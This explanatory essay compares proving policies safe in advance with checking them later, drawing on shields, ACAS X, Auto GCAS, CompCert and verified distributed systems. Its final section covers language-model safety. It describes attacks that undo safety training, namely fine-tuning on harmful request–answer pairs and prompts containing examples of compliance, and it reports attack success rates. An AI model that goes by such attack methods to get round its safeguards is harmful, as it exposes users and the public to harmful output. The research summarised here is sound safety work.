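A proof that a policy stays safe over whole runs shows that it never reaches an unsafe state if the world behaves as the model describes. When the world behaves differently, the proof no longer rules out an accident, though the policy may still avoid one.

A policy proven safe in a model may be unsafe in situations the model leaves out. Including situations that never occur does not weaken the guarantee. For example, a cart that is provably safe on a floor that may be wet is also safe on a dry floor.

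### When the brakes fail

Suppose the cart is one cell from the wall at speed 2. In the model, the brakes always work, so the cart can slow to 1, reach the wall and then stop. The safety game therefore counts this state as safe. Now suppose each braking step has an independent 10% chance of failing. If the first step fails, the cart moves two cells and crashes. If only the second fails, the cart is at the wall and still moving, so it also crashes. Both steps succeed with probability 0.9², or 81%, so the risk of a crash from this "safe" state is 19%.

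Extra distance helps a great deal. If braking fails once at d = 5 and v = 2, the cart ends up at d = 3 and v = 2, which is still in the safe region. The proof applies again from there, as long as the brakes don't fail again.

| Distance when the cart starts braking from speed 2 | Risk of a crash |
|---|---|
| 1 cell | 19% |
| 3 cells | 2% |
| 5 cells | 0.2% |

These figures hold only if the failures are independent. If a cable snaps and the brakes never work again, the extra cells only delay the crash.

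The designer can add brake failures to the model. If the brakes may fail up to k times during a stop, the cart may hold or accelerate to speed v′ only if it has at least v′(v′ + 1)/2 + k·v′ cells ahead of it. At speed 3, it needs 6 cells for k = 0, 9 for k = 1 and 12 for k = 2. If the brakes may fail every time, no distance is enough even at speed 1, so the only provably safe policy is to never move the cart.

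The designer therefore has to trade caution against usefulness. Each failure added to the model makes the proof's condition more likely to hold in reality, but it also makes the cart slower. The proof can't determine how many failures to include, so the designer needs evidence about real brakes.

### Other ways a model can be wrong

Leaving out brake failure is an error in the model's dynamics, its description of how things move. A model may also omit an object, such as a person who steps between the cart and the wall. The sensor may also misread the state even when the dynamics are right. A spare cell makes up for a small misreading, but not for a frozen sensor. These are all mistakes about how the world behaves, unlike a missing requirement, which is a mistake about what counts as harm.

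The agent may also be outside the safe region. Somebody might push the cart, or switch the policy on when the cart is two cells from the wall and moving at speed 3. The safety game permits no action there, so the programmer has to decide what the policy does.

A barrier function can sometimes guide a system back towards the safe region after it has left. Suppose a gust pushes a drone too close to a building, so that its safety margin h₀ is negative. If the drone can still satisfy the barrier inequality, its margin stays at or above h₀e^(−γt). This bound rises towards zero, so the drone moves back towards the safe region. The cart can't do this, because braking can't recover lost distance.

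### What a synthesised system does after an assumption fails

Some synthesised systems behave badly after an assumption is violated, even when they could easily have recovered. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, by Roderick Bloem and three colleagues, gives the example of an arbiter that must grant every request immediately but never grant two together. Its specification assumes that two requests never arrive together. If that happens even once, the specification allows the arbiter to ignore every later request, and a tool that minimises circuit size may produce an arbiter that does so. A sensible arbiter would refuse one of the two requests and continue to handle later ones normally.

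Bloem and colleagues argue that a good system should do four things: meet its guarantees when the assumptions hold, meet them as well as possible when the assumptions fail, keep trying when success isn't certain, and help the environment satisfy the assumptions. Standard synthesis achieves only the first. They reviewed methods for the other three and found shortcomings in each.

One of these methods, k-resilience, requires the system to tolerate up to k violations between periods long enough for it to recover. The cart with room for k failed braking steps is a simple example. The cart is protected because its plan allows for those failures in advance, but it has no guarantee beyond k failures.

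Best-effort strategies are for states where the worst case can't be avoided. Suppose the cart is one cell from the wall at speed 2, on a floor that may be wet. The cart could slide and crash even if it brakes, so the ordinary algorithm treats braking and holding speed as equally hopeless. A best-effort strategy brakes, because holding speed always causes a crash, while braking avoids one if the floor is dry at that moment. Another option is to alert a human operator before the situation becomes hopeless, which only helps if somebody is available and has time to act.

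Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026), in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, warn that designers may choose assumptions mainly to make synthesis succeed. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008), in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, showed how to take a specification that no system can satisfy and compute an assumption, as weak as possible, that makes the specification achievable. The designer then knows which assumption a proof requires, but somebody still has to check whether it holds in the real environment.

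Georgescu and colleagues repair a specification after a violation. In one example, an arbiter must not grant access to a bus while it is locked, and the specification assumes that the bus is never locked. When a lock occurs, an earlier repair method drops both the assumption and the rule, so the new arbiter ignores locks. A better repair assumes only that the bus is unlocked infinitely often, which keeps all the original guarantees. In their five case studies, Georgescu and colleagues found repairs that kept every guarantee. *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (2024) applies a similar idea to robots, which relax the violated assumption and acquire new skills to finish the task. Repair works if the system survives the first violation. An arbiter usually will, but a cart one cell from the wall will crash before its specification can be repaired.

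### Shields built from limited data

Engineers often know what can happen but not how likely it is, so they estimate the probabilities from trials. Suppose they test the cart's brakes 20 times and see no failures. The point estimate of the failure rate is zero, and a shield that uses it will treat the brakes as perfect. But brakes that fail 10% of the time would have about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of passing all 20 tests.

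A confidence interval accounts for this uncertainty. After 20 tests without a failure, the standard 95% interval for the failure rate runs from 0 to 17%. At the upper end, a cart at d = 1 and v = 2 has a 31% risk of crashing. A shield that uses the highest rate in the interval and limits the risk to 5% would keep the cart out of this state until the shield had data from 144 tests without a failure.

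Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) build shields on this principle in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They estimate an interval for every transition probability that affects safety, then assume an opponent chooses the value within each interval. They prove that if the true probabilities lie within these intervals, every policy the shield allows keeps the chance of breaking the rule at or below the chosen limit p, both during training and in later use. In the experiments, the intervals were wide enough to contain all the true probabilities with at least 95% confidence.

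They tested the shields in six simulated environments:

| Environment | Rule | Required probability of keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | Use the fast mode at most 50 times in 100 steps | 50% |
| Media streaming, variant | Keep a danger level at or below 20 | 50% |
| Grid with bombs | Never enter a bomb cell | 50% |
| Grid with bombs, variant | After hitting a bomb, reach a medic within 10 steps and stay for another step | 99% |
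| Pac-Man | Avoid the ghost | 95% |
| Pac-Man with slipping | Avoid the ghost | 50% |

The experiments used between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state, and each experiment was repeated with three random seeds. Shields based on point estimates often missed the required safety level at small and moderate sample sizes, although the agents earned high rewards. Shields based on intervals met the required level but earned less, especially with few samples. With too little data, as in the slippery Pac-Man maze, the intervals were so wide that no shield could meet the requirement. As the sample grew, the results approached those of a shield with the exact probabilities.

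Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, so one failure changes the measured safety rate by almost seven percentage points. That is too coarse to confirm a 99% requirement, and the theorem is better evidence here than the measurements. The method also needs samples of dangerous actions, which are safe to collect in a simulator but not on a real drone.

Data alone can't show that an event is impossible. The 144 successful tests don't rule out a brake failure that happens once in 10,000 stops. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume either that they know every possible transition in advance or that each one has at least some known minimum probability. If a rare event violates this assumption, the guarantee no longer holds.

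### Checking the model during use

A system can also compare its model with what happens while it runs. Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, introduced an early way to combine such checks with safety proofs. Their agent starts with several candidate models, each with a provably safe controller, and proceeds as follows:

1. Allow only actions that are safe according to every remaining model.
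2. Take one of these actions and observe the result.
3. Discard every model in which that result was impossible, then repeat.

Suppose it is unknown whether the floor is dry or so slippery that every move carries the cart one cell too far. The cart must first follow the stricter rule for the slippery floor. A single move at speed 1 shows which it is, because the cart travels one cell on a dry floor and two on a slippery one. If the floor is dry, the cart can drive faster from then on. But no number of normal moves can refute a model in which the floor *may* be slippery at any moment.

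Fulton and Platzer tested this on a simulated car that follows another vehicle while an unknown factor distorts its acceleration. Over 1,000 training episodes, their agent had no crashes, while their earlier method, justified speculative control, had 204. They prove that the agent stays safe if one of the starting models is accurate. If none is, the agent may eventually discard them all. As written, their basic algorithm then treats every action as safe, because it has no models left to check actions against. An engineer who uses this method should add a rule for that case, such as stopping.

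Runtime checks have two further limits. An alarm can come too late to be useful. At d = 1 and v = 2, for example, the first sign of failed brakes is the crash. The check also relies on the same sensors as the policy. If the distance sensor always reads one cell too many, every change in its readings still matches the model, so the check never raises an alarm.

A self-driving car must check its assumptions about conditions such as visibility, sensor confidence and the state of the road. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, argues that the car must also work out how changes in these conditions affect safe operation. A model that predicts traffic well may not capture these effects. For example, it may have learned that collisions are more common in fog without representing how fog affects the car's ability to stop in time.

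### Shields that adapt

An adaptive shield starts with cautious assumptions and relaxes them as measurements come in. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, use the example of a train whose actual acceleration is θu + φ when the controller requests u, where θ and φ are not known exactly. If the strongest braking request is B, the shield can assume a braking rate of at least θ_min·B − φ_max, where θ_min is the lowest possible θ and φ_max is the highest possible φ.

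For example, let B = 1 and v = 2. If θ is at least 0.5 and φ is at most 0.1, the guaranteed braking rate is 0.4 and the train needs up to v²/(2 × 0.4) = 5 units of distance to stop. If measurements show that θ is at least 0.9 and φ is at most 0.05, the guaranteed rate rises to 0.85 and the stopping distance falls to about 2.4. A single proof covers all possible bounds, so nobody has to redo it while the train is running.

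Noisy measurements may produce a wrong bound, so each update uses part of a safety budget. The agent can learn when to use this budget and which measurements to combine, but it must choose without seeing their values. Otherwise it could keep the readings that happen to permit faster driving. Feng and colleagues prove that in any environment that satisfies the shield's assumptions, a run stays safe with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is the initial budget.

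In the table, higher returns are better, and the last column gives the average number of crashes during training without a shield. Agents with either kind of shield never crashed.

| Task | Return, no shield | Return, fixed shield | Return, adaptive shield | Crashes, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hilly track | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 111 |
| Train on varied, irregular tracks | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 103 |
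| Train on varied, smoother tracks with noisier sensors | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 94 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 326 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987 |

Adaptation recovered much of the performance lost with a fixed shield. The difference was largest for the robot, which can't cross the river safely until it has found the bridge. But all the test environments were compatible with their shields, so the absence of crashes shows only that the method works when its assumptions hold.

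*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, from August 2026, learns the transition probabilities during training. The agent knows which transitions are possible, and the method recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes from the data collected so far. A very cautious shield can block the actions that would show it to be too cautious, so the agent takes a random action 5% of the time, even if the shield forbids it. As a result, training isn't fully protected.

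The researchers ran each configuration 100 times in five simulated environments, with a 5% risk threshold for each decision. In four environments, the final policies had an accident in 0% to 4.5% of episodes. In the fifth, where an aircraft had to avoid another plane, the rate was 8.3%. The shield there often found no action below the threshold, so it allowed the actions closest to the safest one. It also tended to keep the agent on the first tolerable route, because it overestimated the risk of unfamiliar routes. In a task near a gravity well, unshielded policies had an accident in 99.2% of episodes, compared with 3.9% for policies with the adaptive shield. But the adaptive shield led to a reward of only 8.27, while a shield with the true probabilities led to 19.86, with an accident rate of 4.5%.

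Such a shield can learn that brakes fail 10% of the time only if somebody has listed brake failure as a possibility. More data can correct a wrong number in the model, but this method cannot add an event the model omits.

### Does checking afterwards avoid the problem?

A proof about whole runs depends on a model of the environment, even when the proof is done after training. If that model assumes perfect brakes, a policy that relies on them will pass verification. Tests in a simulator with perfect brakes have the same weakness.

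Real-world trials use the actual brakes, so they don't need a model of them. In the robot navigation study by He and colleagues, for example, trials on the real robot revealed a rise in collisions that the model-based check had missed.

But trials cover few cases. If the brakes fail on one stop in 10,000, a test of 300 stops has a 97% chance of including no failure. Tests on a dry summer track also reveal little about braking on ice. Trials have the same advantage and drawback however the policy was made, because engineers can test a synthesised policy on the same track. If it fails there, they can use the failure to correct the model and synthesise the policy again.

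### Do learned policies cope better with the unexpected?

A trained neural network may plausibly handle such a situation better than a synthesised policy. It produces an action for every input and often treats similar states alike, so it may brake sensibly in a state that was absent from its training. Training can also include varied conditions, such as different masses or floors. A synthesised table may have no entry, or only an arbitrary one, for a state outside the safe region.

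However, that comparison is partly about the form of the policy. The linear program that Zhu and colleagues verified for their pendulum also produces an action for every angle and speed, including those outside the region covered by the proof. A network always produces an action, but its training gives no particular reason to expect a good one in unfamiliar states. When Haroon and colleagues tested policies after a 30% change in mass, their quadrotor policy still never needed its safety filter, but their pole-balancing policy needed its filter far more often than before.

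A method reported to be robust to new conditions can still depend on a correct model of them. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, report that their shielded agent handles changes between training and use without retraining, by simulating how its shield will intervene and looking for a better route. The safety guarantee still requires a safe fallback controller and a model that contains every transition possible in the new environment, which someone other than the agent must supply.

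*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) tested agents on simulated tasks outside their training conditions. The agents' shield infers hidden features of the dynamics from what the agent observes and blocks actions that look unsafe given the remaining uncertainty. Shielded agents had fewer safety violations than the comparison methods and performed about as well. This is evidence that adapting the shield helps a learned policy in new conditions, but it doesn't show whether learned policies generalise better than synthesised ones.

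A direct test would give both kinds of policy the same task and the same information, then change the world in ways that neither design team had anticipated. The shield's model would have to stay the same, because rerunning software such as Pranger and Könighofer's, which generates the model from the simulated world, would remove the mismatch being tested. The test should also count severe accidents separately from minor ones, because a policy that fails less often in unfamiliar conditions may still cause more severe accidents when it does fail.

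## What does the record of systems in use show?

Experience with real systems shows where faults turn up after people have worked hard to keep them out, though it can't replace such a test. The best-documented cases come from aviation and from software with machine-checked proofs. Some of these systems protect people every day, while others never got beyond a prototype.

### Collision avoidance between aircraft

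After a series of mid-air collisions, the US Federal Aviation Administration began work in the 1970s on TCAS, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Large passenger aircraft must now carry it. Its successor, ACAS X, gives the same kind of advice but looks it up in a table computed by an optimisation program.

The program used a Markov decision process with estimated probabilities that each aircraft would climb, descend or turn. It assigned a large penalty to a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, and a small penalty to each piece of advice, because advice disturbs pilots. It worked backwards through the possible encounters to find the advice with the lowest expected penalty in each situation. Safety was therefore a soft constraint, since the program could select advice with a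 slightly higher risk of collision if that meant fewer alarms.

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, checked this table while ACAS X was still in development. The table was too large for them to follow every entry through all its possible futures, so they worked out separately when each piece of advice is safe:

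1. They assumed that both aircraft fly straight, that the other aircraft keeps its speed, and that the pilot obeys the advice with at least a given acceleration.
2. For advice to climb, they calculated the lowest path an obedient pilot could fly.
3. They counted the advice as safe if the other aircraft would stay outside the collision zone on this path and on every higher one.
4. They used a theorem prover to show that a pilot who receives only safe advice never has a near collision under these assumptions.

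For example, suppose the pilot of a level aircraft must climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second, and accelerates to that rate at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity. Once the aircraft has reached that rate, it has gained at least 25t − 39 feet after t seconds. Another aircraft approaches head-on at the same height, closing at 1,000 feet per second. If the two start 10,500 feet apart, they come within 500 feet horizontally after 10 seconds. By then the first aircraft has climbed at least 211 feet, so the advice is safe. If they start 5,500 feet apart, the pilot has only 5 seconds and may gain only 86 feet, which is not enough.

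Jeannin and colleagues compared this rule with the table's advice at all 648.6 billion points of its grid. If the pilot reacted after three seconds, the advice was safe, or no safe advice existed, at 97.7% of the points. At the other 2.3%, about 15 billion points, the table's advice was not provably safe although a provably safe alternative existed. These percentages don't measure the risk to passengers, because they count table entries rather than flights and the grid is finer where danger is greater.

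In one of these cases, an aircraft climbs at 3,000 feet per minute while another, 1,200 feet above it, descends at the same rate. If both continued, they would pass through the same altitude long before they met horizontally. If the first pilot follows the table's instruction to stop climbing, the two aircraft nearly collide about 20 seconds later. Jeannin and colleagues traced the mistake mainly to poor estimates of horizontal timing, and the developers began to improve those estimates.

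Many of the 15 billion cases were harmless, because ACAS X can revise its advice every second. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, therefore looked for advice that later revisions might not be able to correct. They found between 32 million and 899 million such cases, depending on how quickly and strongly they assumed the pilot would react. Some of these may also be harmless, because the conditions for safety are deliberately cautious. The comparison covered only the points of the grid, so they call it a thorough test of the table rather than a verification. They also report that the developers' simulations had independently revealed one of the faults.

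The later check was useful partly because it didn't reuse the model behind the table. It treated motion as continuous, whereas the optimisation had divided it into steps. But it left out turns, sensor errors and any reaction by the other pilot. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) addresses the other pilot's reactions by treating the two pilots as players whose actions may interfere.

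Designers can also build the safety conditions from the check into the system. Jeannin and colleagues talked with the developers about three ways to do this. The optimisation could put a prohibitive penalty on unsafe advice, a shield could replace unsafe advice in flight, or the system could use the conditions in the adjustments it already makes to the table's scores in flight. Kouskoulas, Schmidt and colleagues used similar conditions to build a controller that can also monitor another controller and intervene at the last safe moment.

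A table with known faults may still be better than the alternatives. Autonomy Global's *ACAS X Takes Aviation Safety to a Higher Level* reports on an MIT simulation of the 2025 collision between an airliner and a military helicopter near Washington. The helicopter version of ACAS X was the only system tested that consistently avoided the collision.

### The neural-network version

ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, advises turning left or right. Its table was so large that engineers proposed training neural networks to reproduce it in less memory. The early prototype consists of 45 small networks, each with 300 ReLUs. Each network takes five numbers describing the encounter and scores five pieces of advice, with the lowest score being the best.

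These networks became a standard test for verifiers, together with ten safety properties. One property requires that "clear of conflict", the advice that no action is needed, never be rated worst when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. According to *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023), 34 of the 45 networks violate this property. For one of them, the paper's method counted at least 23,547 violating inputs, with each input rounded to three decimal places. A violation may cause an unnecessary turn, but it doesn't show that the aircraft would collide.

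Researchers had to check whole encounters to find out whether the networks would prevent collisions. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) set up the problem this way. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) worked backwards from collisions to the situations that could lead to them. They rounded the aircraft's state before the networks received it, so that all states in a small region led to the same advice.

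The prototype was unsafe even with perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advice, ideal manoeuvres and another aircraft that flew straight. Real conditions are harder, so these assumptions strengthen the finding of danger, though they would have weakened a proof of safety. The finding concerns an early prototype, however, and doesn't establish whether the original table had the same fault. *Reluplex* had verified properties of single decisions for the same family of networks five years earlier, but those proofs had left the main question unanswered.

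### A filter around a human pilot

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) stops fighter aircraft from flying into the ground. Weber (2024) reports in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* that such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. They happen when a pilot is disoriented, distracted or unconscious. The US Air Force Research Laboratory, Lockheed Martin and NASA developed the system, and the Air Force began using it on F-16s in 2014.

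The pilot corresponds to the bare policy in a learned system, and Auto GCAS corresponds to the filter. Auto GCAS keeps predicting the path the aircraft would take if it rolled upright and pulled up immediately, and compares this path with a stored map of the terrain. When waiting any longer would bring the path too close to the ground, the system takes over and flies the recovery.

The calculation is similar to the one for the cart's stopping distance. As a rough example, a jet diving at 30 degrees and 250 metres per second loses about 210 metres of height if it pulls up at 5 g. Each second of delay adds another 125 metres to the loss. The system therefore has to act early enough to clear the ground, but not so early that it interferes with deliberate low flying. Air Combat Command says the design rules require the system to activate only when necessary to prevent a crash. Pilots can override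 it.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives the official count as 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, so the official figure may be out of date.

Counting a save requires a judgement about what would have happened without the system. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) describes an easy case, because an unconscious pilot could not have recovered the aircraft. In other cases, the pilot might have pulled up in time. A count of saves also leaves out unnecessary interventions and crashes the system failed to prevent. The laboratory states that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from flying into terrain, but this is an estimate of its potential that the number of saves can't confirm.

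Even so, the record is good evidence that a filter can protect people without anyone verifying the policy inside it. Here the policy is the pilot, and nobody could prove that a pilot will never lose consciousness. The filter protects only against the danger it was designed for, so engineers built a separate system, Auto ACAS, to prevent collisions with other aircraft. They have since combined the two into one system.

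### Random tests of a proved compiler

Compilers translate programmers' code into machine instructions. A faulty compiler can introduce errors into a correct program, even one that has been proved correct. The developers of CompCert, a compiler for most of the C language, wrote its central part together with a machine-checked proof that translation preserves a program's meaning.

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested CompCert and ten other compilers with Csmith, which generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the outputs. If one compiler's output differed from the others, that compiler was probably wrong. Csmith had to avoid programs to which the C standard gives no definite meaning, since compilers can correctly produce different outputs for those.

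In three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 bugs, including 202 in LLVM and 79 in GCC, two widely used compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. CompCert was no exception, but its errors were in different places:

- **Unproved front end.** Six bugs produced wrong code. In one, CompCert compared −1 with a number that was either 0 or 1, and concluded that −1 was larger. It had treated −1 as an unsigned number, which turns it into a very large positive one.
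- **Incomplete model of the processor.** The description of the PowerPC processor omitted the maximum size of a number in one type of instruction. CompCert could therefore produce instructions that didn't exist, although the next program in the chain rejected them.
- **Proved middle part.** Yang and colleagues found no wrong-code bugs here, although they found such bugs in every other compiler.

After CompCert's developer extended the proof to cover more of the front end, Yang and colleagues found no wrong-code errors in the new version in about six years of processor time. They had designed Csmith to look for bugs in the middle part of compilers, so too little searching is unlikely to explain why they found none there. They concluded that developing a compiler's optimisations within a proof framework has real benefits. CompCert is probably the best example of building correctness in, though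 it supports a smaller part of C than its competitors.

### Where verified distributed systems fail

A distributed system keeps data on several servers, which follow a protocol to keep the data consistent even when messages arrive late or a server crashes. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They spent more than eight months reading and testing the code, and found 16 bugs.

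| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the proved program to the network and disk | 11 | A server cleared its old backup before saving the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| Specification | 2 | A check repeated a condition that was already known to hold, so it could never fail |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool accepted any program if the prover crashed |

Nine of the eleven bugs in the connecting code could make servers crash or hang. One arose when a function generated from verified code ran out of memory, which the proof had not covered. The other specification bug concerned duplicate requests, which IronFleet handled correctly even though its specification didn't require it to. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this handling by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers didn't consider the missing requirement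 a bug, because they understood the requirement differently.

Fonseca and colleagues searched specifically for errors in the protocols and found none. For comparison, they examined a year of bug reports for four unverified systems that organisations were using and found 12 protocol bugs, at least one in each system. They attribute the difference to redundancy, since a proved component fails only if the programmer makes a mistake and a matching fault in the specification or verifier hides it.

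Proving parts of a system correct doesn't protect the code that connects them to the unproved parts, where a single mistake can cause a failure. Fonseca and colleagues therefore built tests for this code. The tests simulate duplicated messages, interrupted disk writes and similar faults, and they detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

### Newer studies

The pattern was similar in April 2026, when the developer behind the blog kirancodes.me tested lean-zip, a compression program that AI agents had written and proved correct. In the post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, an AI agent ran the program more than 105 million times on inputs designed to break it. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found one in the runtime of Lean, the language used for both the program and its proofs. It also found a way to crash the unverified code that reads archive files.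 The lack of memory errors in the verified code is only weak evidence that the proofs helped, because Lean prevents most such errors in any program.

*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) is less favourable to proof. It describes 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs, two cryptographic libraries from the company Cryspen. Nine were in unverified code, and one of those caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in the verified specifications and proofs, and included a wrong constant, a missing step and a false proof.

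The findings led to a public dispute. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* acknowledges that not all of libcrux is verified. The company also wrote in February 2026 that nobody had found bugs in the verified code. Kobeissi's firm, Symbolic Software, rejected this in *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026), and the current version of the paper, from June, lists the four faults in verified material. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, but reports that the two projects differ considerably in how they document the limits of their proofs and whether they rerun the proofs when the code changes.

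*Vero* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that write verified software, also had faulty specifications. An audit found 38 of them in 9 of the benchmark's 43 published projects. Many lacked a necessary condition on their inputs, so even the reference program failed to meet them. These were test projects, not software in use, but the audit shows that such errors can remain in published work.

Checking existing systems can also reveal serious faults. *Specula* (2026) presents a tool that writes a formal model of a system's code and searches the model's possible runs for violations. The tool found 249 bugs in 48 concurrent and distributed systems, 200 of them through this search. Developers had confirmed 68 of the 89 bugs reported to them. Unlike the proofs of IronFleet and Verdi, the search can't show that a system has no protocol bugs left, but it works on software written without a proof in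 mind.

### The missing comparison

These cases support the view that proof removes many errors from the parts it covers. Yang's and Fonseca's teams both searched those parts for errors, and both found errors in comparable unproved software. But the evidence comes from one compiler and three prototypes, and Kobeissi's findings show that the view doesn't hold everywhere.

The record provides much less evidence on whether to build safety in or check for it later. Most of the comparisons in it are between software with a proof and software without one. CompCert's developers built the proof along with the program, Jeannin and colleagues checked a finished table, and Auto GCAS filters a policy that nobody could prove safe. Since the three systems do different jobs, their failure rates can't show which approach works better.

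The teams also differed. Specialists spent years on the verified systems, and some of those systems' reliability may come from the specialists' skill and care. Fonseca and colleagues decline to compare total bug counts because the unverified systems were much larger and had many more features. Of the 555 bugs sampled from the unverified systems, 390 were in storage and management tools, including features none of the verified prototypes had.

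In *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a mailing-list reply to the study, Jones (2017) argues that the relevant question is which technique produces the most reliable software for the same resources. None of these cases provides an answer. The student experiments by Runge and colleagues came closer, but used only very short programs. For a learned policy, a fair comparison would also have to count the resources used to build the environment model, the computing time for training and proof, and the work of repairing policies that fail a check.

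## Does the argument hold for language models and AI agents?

A language model is also a policy, because it takes the text so far and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. But the case for building safety in relies on a precise rule and an environment model, and nobody has either for most of what language models do. The case is stronger for AI agents, which are language models that act through software such as email programs and databases, because engineers can write precise rules for those actions.

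### Why "built in" means less for text

Rules about wording are easy to enforce. If a program sets the probability of a banned token to zero at every step, the model can never produce that token. This is a simple pre-shield, and its environment model is exact because each choice just adds one token to the text.

Harm is harder to rule out because someone would have to define it and predict what each reader will do with the text. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) states that attempts to draw a precise line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour usually leave grey areas that people can exploit.

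Training alone can't make a harmful text impossible. A language model computes a score zᵢ for each token and turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

The exponential function is always positive, so a language model gives every token, and therefore every finite text, some probability. Many systems discard the least likely tokens during generation, but they choose those tokens by probability, not by harm. Training can still make harmful answers rare. If a model gave a harmful answer to one request in a million, a service handling 100 million requests a day would produce about 100 harmful answers daily. Built-in safety in a language model is therefore usually a statistical tendency, closer to a soft constraint than to a shield.

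### Safety from the start of training

Developers first pretrain a language model on a huge amount of text, much of it from the web, so that it learns to predict the next token. They then train it further on chosen examples that teach it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, argue that this later training only suppresses harmful behaviour that the model has already learned. They therefore moved much of the safety work into pretraining. They scored web text for harm from 0 (safest) to 5 and changed the training data in four ways:

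- A language model rewrote text with scores of 1 to 3 to add context. For example, a web page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains this history to a child.
- Text with a score of 4 or 5 became dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why.
- A language model turned these dialogues into educational articles about the ethics involved.
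- A special warning token appeared at random positions in harmful passages, making up 5% of their length. When the finished model writes, a search procedure can drop the half of the possible continuations that are most likely to lead to this token.

Maini and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters and measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts a model complied with. Right after pretraining, the rate was 44% for an ordinary model and 11% for one with the safety changes. Further training to refuse harmful requests then brought both rates down to similarly low levels.

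The difference returned when Maini and colleagues trained the models on school mathematics problems, which contain nothing harmful. The ordinary model's attack success rate rose to 38.8%, while the model with all the safety changes had a rate of about 8%. The table shows the rate after the mathematics training as they added the safety changes one at a time.

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
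|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with ethics articles | 20.0% |
| The same, with warning tokens | About 8% |

Filtering alone made the model less safe than no filtering. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model doesn't learn how to respond to harmful material if it has never seen any.

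They also tested whether the warning tokens have to come early. When they pretrained a model in the ordinary way and added the tokens only in later training, the attack success rate was about 30%, compared with 8% for early tokens. But the model with early tokens seems to have had the other data changes as well, so it is fairer to compare how much the tokens themselves lowered the rate. The drop was about 12 percentage points in pretraining (from 20% to 8%) and 9 points in later training (from 38.8% to 30%). Early tokens still removed a larger share of the remaining failures, but timing explains less of the result than comparing 30% with 8% suggests.

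The gain was much smaller against people who deliberately tried to undo it. O'Brien and colleagues trained an ordinary model and a filtered model from the same project on 3,900 examples of harmful requests and answers, and the filtered model resisted only slightly better. It was also considerably more vulnerable to prompts that contained examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. Circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, protected these models well, so the later safeguard worked better than the earlier one in this test.

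### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues got better results when they filtered out specific knowledge. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, without text that could help somebody develop biological weapons. For safety, they measured this with a public test of related but fairly harmless facts. Their filter worked in two stages:

1. A program searched each document for terms from a list and passed any document with at least two of them to the next stage.
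2. A small classifier judged whether the document really contained the unwanted knowledge, and the program removed it if so.

A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document that failed the first stage, 8.4% of the pretraining set. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power used for training. On questions that other models couldn't answer by exploiting clues in the answer options, an unfiltered model scored 43.6% and a filtered one scored 33.9%, while random guessing would score 25%. Scores on unrelated subjects hardly changed.

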